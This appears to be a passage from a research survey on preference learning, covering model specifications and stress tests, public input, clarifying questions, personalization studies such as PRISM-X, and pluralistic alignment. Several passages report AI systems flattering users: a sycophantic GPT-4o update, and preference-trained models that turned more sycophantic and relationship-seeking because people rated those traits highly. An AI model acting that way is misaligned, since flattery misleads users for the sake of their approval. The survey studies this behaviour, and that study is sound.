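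In two safety datasets, principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on an answer, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would more often describe them as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people enforce can differ greatly from those they write down.

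Those figures depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When asked for its own overall preference, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 9.3% of HH-RLHF pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.6%. Some of the annotators' apparent arbitrariness may therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o. A consensus can also consist of a single principle when the other 20 favor neither response, and an annotator may have had a good reason for going against it that the principles don't cover.

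Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts between principles, and that narrowing the principles has the opposite effect.

The researchers also ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in conflicts. On HH-RLHF, reward models fine-tuned on the human choices ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Policies trained with those reward models differed from the annotators on far more pairs, 71% for a Llama model (up from 69% before training) and 44% for a Mistral model (up from 39%). A policy can thus fail to learn people's priorities even when its reward model has learned them. However, the policies in this test chose between two given answers, and the answers they write themselves might follow a different order.

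### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps on a larger scale. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and an AI judge rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. The ratings differed widely between models on more than 70,000 requests.

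That share, nearly a quarter, doesn't estimate how often principles conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Disagreement between models still helped identify problems in OpenAI's specification. Three AI evaluators checked answers from five OpenAI models against it. By majority vote, they found problems with all five answers on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the models strongly disagreed. Because all five models could break even a clear rule for the same reason, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also read individual cases to look for problems in the specification itself. In some, they found that answering a risky question would violate a safety rule, while refusing would violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

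In other cases, the specification did not determine which answer was better. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The evaluators judged every answer compliant, although some were clearly more useful. A specification that only separates acceptable from unacceptable answers gives a preference function no basis for choosing between two acceptable ones, and many open-ended prompts have more than one acceptable answer.

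The evaluator models reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.42). For example, one answer outlined a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, as a parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than oversights, so a judge's verdict still depends partly on its own interpretation even when the specification is in its prompt.

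### Public input

Developers can ask the public which principles to adopt. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process that uses Polis, an online discussion platform, to gather people's views, turns those views into a constitution, and fine-tunes a model to follow it. Participants vote on general rules, so they don't see how a rule would change particular answers.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from answers instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

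The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. It may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like.

Where the rankings differed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers weighed considerations that participants hadn't seen, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. The study focused on preferences that participants shared, so it doesn't show how to write a rule when the public is divided.

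### Norms for a role

The criteria discussed so far are a more precise way to record what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should instead be aligned with the norms appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, an annotator who marks one answer as less harmful is applying a standard of harmlessness rather than reporting a personal taste, and a model can learn an approximation of that standard from the comparison.

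This changes what counts as an error. Suppose 70% of students prefer a tutor that gives the full solution. A preference function that outputs 0.7 for that tutor represents their preferences accurately. But if a good tutor helps students learn to solve problems themselves, a developer has a reason to train the model to give hints, even though the students reported their preferences correctly. The flattering GPT-4o update is similar because users liked its answers, but a good adviser wouldn't encourage unfounded doubts.

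The argument helps less with taste. A good assistant should write a competent metaphor about time, but that role gives no reason to prefer comparing time to a river over comparing it to a tailor. Once both answers meet the norms, only the reader's preference remains as a basis for choosing between them.

One objection is that the norms still depend on someone's preferences. People who disagree about answers may also disagree about what makes a good tutor, and at present companies have the final say. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, according to the Harvard Gazette, but acknowledges that its constitution doesn't derive its authority from the people it affects.

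A defender can reply that norms, unlike tastes, come with reasons others can examine, and that people who want different answers can still accept the same rule, just as two sports teams that both want to win can agree on a rulebook. This reply is convincing for honesty, where OpenAI's participants and the Model Spec largely agreed, but weaker for political and sexual content, where they often didn't. Agreement on the wording also doesn't ensure agreement on how to apply it. In the stress tests, each pair of evaluators read the same specification but reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time.

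## Asking users and adapting to individuals

Suppose 60% of the people who send a prompt mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. An answer that commits to one reading suits at most 60% of these users, however carefully developers collect comparisons or write criteria. If the model first asks a question that identifies the right reading 90% of the time, its answer suits 90%. Let c be the value lost by asking, as a fraction of the value of a suitable answer. Asking is worthwhile when 0.9 − c > 0.6, so c must be below 0.3. If 95% of users meant the same thing, a model that followed the replies to this question would do worse than one that assumed the majority reading without asking, even if c were zero.

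### Choosing a question

Active preference elicitation treats asking as a series of decisions:

1. List what the user might want and give each possibility a probability.
2. For each candidate question, predict the replies and how each would change those probabilities.
3. Ask the question that would reduce uncertainty most on average, and update the probabilities after the reply.
4. Answer when no remaining question would help enough to justify another exchange.

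Suppose a user asks a model to "Write a toast for Sam", and the model assigns a 40% probability to the user wanting a serious wedding toast and 20% each to a funny wedding toast, a serious retirement toast and a funny retirement toast. The entropy of this distribution is 1.92 bits. Asking about the occasion would remove 0.97 bits on average, while asking "Do you want a funny wedding toast?" would remove only 0.72. If the user replies that it's a wedding, the probability of a serious toast rises to 2/3, and the next question should be about tone.

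Some uncertainty isn't worth removing. An assistant writing a toast could remove a full bit of uncertainty by asking whether the party is on Friday or Saturday, yet the answer might not change the toast. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers a user's values from a few survey answers, therefore picks the question that should reveal most about the responses it needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question would have revealed. *BED-LLM* (2025) applied a similar approach to film recommendations for 200 simulated users. An AI judge rated its recommendations higher than those of a model that chose questions without calculating how much each would reveal.

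### How well models ask

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) introduces RegretBench, which tests whether models ask useful questions and stop asking in time. Each request has several possible meanings. GPT-5 Nano plays a user who means one of them, and the tested model can ask up to five questions before it commits to an answer. It earns 1 point for the right meaning, with deductions for the tokens it writes and for faults such as irrelevant questions.

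The last column of the table compares each model with a reference planner that works with the list of possible meanings. It shows the share of the planner's advantage over answering immediately that each model lost. A model that matches the planner scores 0, and one that does no better than answering immediately scores 1.

| Model | Right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Score | Advantage lost |
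|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

On RegretBench, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout's extra questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking. K2-Think V2's negative score comes mostly from the penalty on the text it generates. RegretBench doesn't penalize the time users spend replying, so it measures the burden on them only indirectly. A different penalty per token could also change the ranking.

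Asking was less worthwhile when users were less helpful. When the simulated user gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent 2.3 turns asking instead of 1.1 and did no better than by answering immediately. Product recommendation, the part of the test closest to open-ended preferences, was also difficult, and the best of the three models tested on it lost 0.99 of the planner's advantage.

Models are much better at using preferences than at discovering them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that success rates on a summarization task often approached 100% when simulated users could comment on a draft without being asked.

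### Comparisons that stop after one turn

Training may discourage models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only the next reply would rather see a complete answer based on a guess than a question. In the opening example, suppose annotators prefer an answer that fits their reading over a question, but prefer a question over an answer that doesn't fit. The question then wins only 40% of its comparisons with the majority's answer, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 lower, although asking would satisfy 50% more users.

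Their alternative is to judge each first response by the outcome of the exchange. Simulated users with different readings of the request reply to the clarifying question, the model answers each of them, and the label favors whichever first response gave more users the answer they expected. In the example, the question wins because it does so for 90% of users, compared with 60% for the direct answer. Pooling several users is essential. If one annotator judged each exchange and ties went to the direct answer, the question would win only when the direct answer was wrong and the question worked, which happens 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time.

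Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on factual questions with three small models that always asked a clarifying question before answering, so training affected only which one they asked. They measured F1, the overlap between a model's answers and the expected ones. Llama 3 scored 31.5 before preference training, 36.5 after training on outcomes, and 30.9 after training on scores from a reward model fitted to 3.8 million one-turn comparisons. Llama 2 scored 25.9 before preference training, 32.8 after training on outcomes, and 28.3 after training on the reward model's scores.

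These results suggest that one-turn comparisons are a poor way to choose which question to ask. They don't show directly that such comparisons penalize asking, because the reward model never compared a question with an answer. Deciding when to ask was also difficult. A Llama 2 model trained to decide this matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions that asked at the same rate.

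### Adapting to one person

A clarifying question helps with one request, whereas a personalized model can reuse what it learns about someone in later requests. Developers can describe the user in the prompt, collect a few comparisons from them, or train a small set of numbers for each person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested the use of a few comparisons with 960 people, who made 10 comparisons of answers about food or 20 comparisons of images. The improvements found with simulated users also appeared with these participants, but the researchers had told them which preferences to adopt, so the study didn't test the method on people's own, vaguer tastes.

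Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalization on the people whose preferences had trained it. They invited back 530 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each participant held conversations on four subjects, talking to four anonymous models side by side each time:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, with its maker's ordinary training.
- The pooled model was the base model after DPO on all the PRISM preferences.
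- The personalized model also had ten learned vectors per user, which it read before the prompt. Each user's vectors were a weighted mix of components shared by everyone.
- The prompted model had 8 or 70 billion parameters and received a description of the user, based on demographics alone or also on a summary of their PRISM data.

| Model | First response chosen | Rating after conversation, compared with base | Weekly price users would pay, compared with base | Length of first response (characters) |
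|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences. Personalization added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and participants' final rankings didn't reliably separate the two trained models. The researchers suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to participants through their prompts, if participants returned with the same interests. They also caution that describing the user in the prompt probably works better with stronger models.

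Length explains part of the result. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. When length was controlled for, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

The two trained models were also more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, which means acting as a friend rather than a tool. GPT-5.4 scored them 0.50 and 0.63 points higher on these traits, respectively, than the other two models, using 10-point scales. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even at equal length. This analysis grouped the pooled and personalized models together, so it doesn't show that adapting to individuals adds flattery beyond that from ordinary preference training. The study also measured reactions within about an hour, not the effects of months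 of use.

### Real and simulated users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements. The simulated user ranked the models based on either the participant's real conversations or new conversations of its own. The table shows how well these rankings matched the participant's. The last row compares participants' rankings with their own ratings of the same conversations.

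| Source of the ranking | Same favorite | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The four models' overall strengths, as judged by people and by simulated users, had a correlation of at least 0.98. This is limited evidence of agreement because it covers only four models, and the simulated users who read real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personalized one. Simulated users can therefore show roughly which model is more popular, but their judgments are poor evidence that a model has adapted to a particular person.

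The order of the models affected simulated users much more than it affected people. After their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, while people did so 24% and 29% of the time. Simulated users also preferred general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and only real people raised subjects such as abortion.

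In the PRISM-X simulation, simulated users were more agreeable, wrote more polished messages and revealed more about themselves than real participants. This is a problem for benchmarks that test clarifying questions, such as RegretBench, because a user who readily supplies details makes asking look more useful than it may be in practice. The simulation used a simple method and an older model, so newer simulators may be more realistic.

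### What anonymous comparisons leave out

To learn what different people want, a model needs data that most preference datasets don't contain. Gölz and colleagues proved that one comparison per user can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each user would have to compare the same pair. If a user's choices follow Bradley-Terry and the user picks an answer with probability p, its utility advantage is proportional to

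log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The k-th term depends on how often the same person would make the same choice k times in a row. One vote per user reveals only the average of the first term, while d votes per user reveal the first d terms.

The Pell Grant example shows the difference. In it, 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility from seeing the grant information and 20% gain 1. Suppose choices are somewhat random, with β = 6 in the formula Gölz and colleagues used. The first group then picks the answer with the information 35% of the time, and the second group picks it 99.8% of the time. That answer gets 48% of single votes and loses, even though it raises average utility. Adding up the terms gives the wrong order with up to five votes per user and the right order with six.

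As the gap in average utility narrows, the number of votes needed per user grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the gap. But Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena users averaged fewer than three votes each in a January 2024 dataset. The theory also assumes that β is known and that repeated votes are independent, though independence is doubtful if people remember their earlier choices.

Three-way choices can also show which tastes go together, which pairwise choices can't. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of three metaphors, A, B and C. If A and B are nearly the same, people who like one will like the other, and a three-way vote will give C about 50% and the others about 25% each. If the three tastes are unrelated, each will get about 33%. The pairwise votes are identical in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025)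 proves that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices can't determine these correlations but best-of-three choices can. This matters for personalization because a correlation lets a model predict one preference from another.

### Learning without annotator identities

In October 2026, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, proposed P3L, a method for personalizing a policy without knowing who made which comparison. It has four steps:

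1. An encoder turns each recorded behavior, such as a simulated robot's movements, into a vector.
2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the loser's vector from the winner's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most.
3. A new user makes some comparisons. Each direction, and its opposite, gets more weight the better it predicts that user's choices.
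4. The weighted directions give a reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for that user.

Reversing a label flips the sign of a difference but doesn't change the line that difference lies on. The crowd's choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which is close to zero when opposed tastes cancel out. In the anonymous version, the encoder doesn't use the labels. P3L can work without identities because it mostly learns how behaviors differ, and the new user's comparisons supply the preferences.

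In a task where a robot arm could reach for four targets, the anonymous version predicted 93.5% of users' choices, compared with 54.7% for a single reward model. In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, it predicted 72% of choices, and a version given users' identities predicted 78%. But the resulting policies completed the user's preferred task only 4.6% of the time without identities and 66% with them, so fairly good predictions did not ensure a useful policy. All the tests were control tasks in which each simulated user had one goal. None involved a language model, and tastes in writing may be harder to reduce to a few directions.

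### Several answers, a chosen view or a population's shares

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-October 2026, distinguishes three aims a model could have when people disagree. Suppose a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

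- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that people hold. An answer would describe all three positions. It fails if it omits one or invents a view that nobody supports.
- Steerable pluralism means following a chosen perspective. If the user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should apply that priority faithfully and not fall back on a stereotype.
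- Distributional pluralism means matching the population's shares. Over many runs, the model would give the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

Matching the share of people who hold each view is useful for simulating a survey but can serve individual users badly. A model that does this, like an AI judge that copies a split vote, would agree with a randomly chosen resident 38% of the time, compared with 50% if it always gave the most popular view. A correct overall figure can also hide errors about groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support a policy, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

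Presenting several answers can also replace a clarifying question when the answers are short. For "Convert 50 degrees", a model can give both conversions in one line, which is quicker for the user than replying to a question. Three full toasts for Sam would take longer to read than a question about the occasion. SLHF's follower is a compromise because it gives another answer only if the user asks for one.

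Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate problem. A model that accurately predicts one person's preferences may not represent the disagreements in a population, and one that matches the share of people who hold each preference may still give a particular user an unsuitable answer.

### Privacy and other people's interests

Personalization usually requires a record of what someone likes. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics and chat history. Inferences from psychological traits or physical reactions were among the least acceptable. Clarifying questions have an advantage here because the user decides what to reveal and the model can discard the reply afterwards.

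Anonymous datasets protect annotators, but they also remove the links between one person's votes that repeated comparisons depend on. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proposes collecting repeats on a small subset of comparisons while the rest stay anonymous. A temporary code would be enough to link the repeats without using names. A model that remembers someone from one month to the next needs a longer-lasting record.

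Knowing one user's preferences perfectly isn't enough to decide how a model should respond when the response affects other people. If a landlord wants a letter that misstates a tenant's rights, a clarifying question will only confirm that the landlord wants it, and a personalized preference model will score the letter highly. For such requests, developers need rules that also account for the other people affected.
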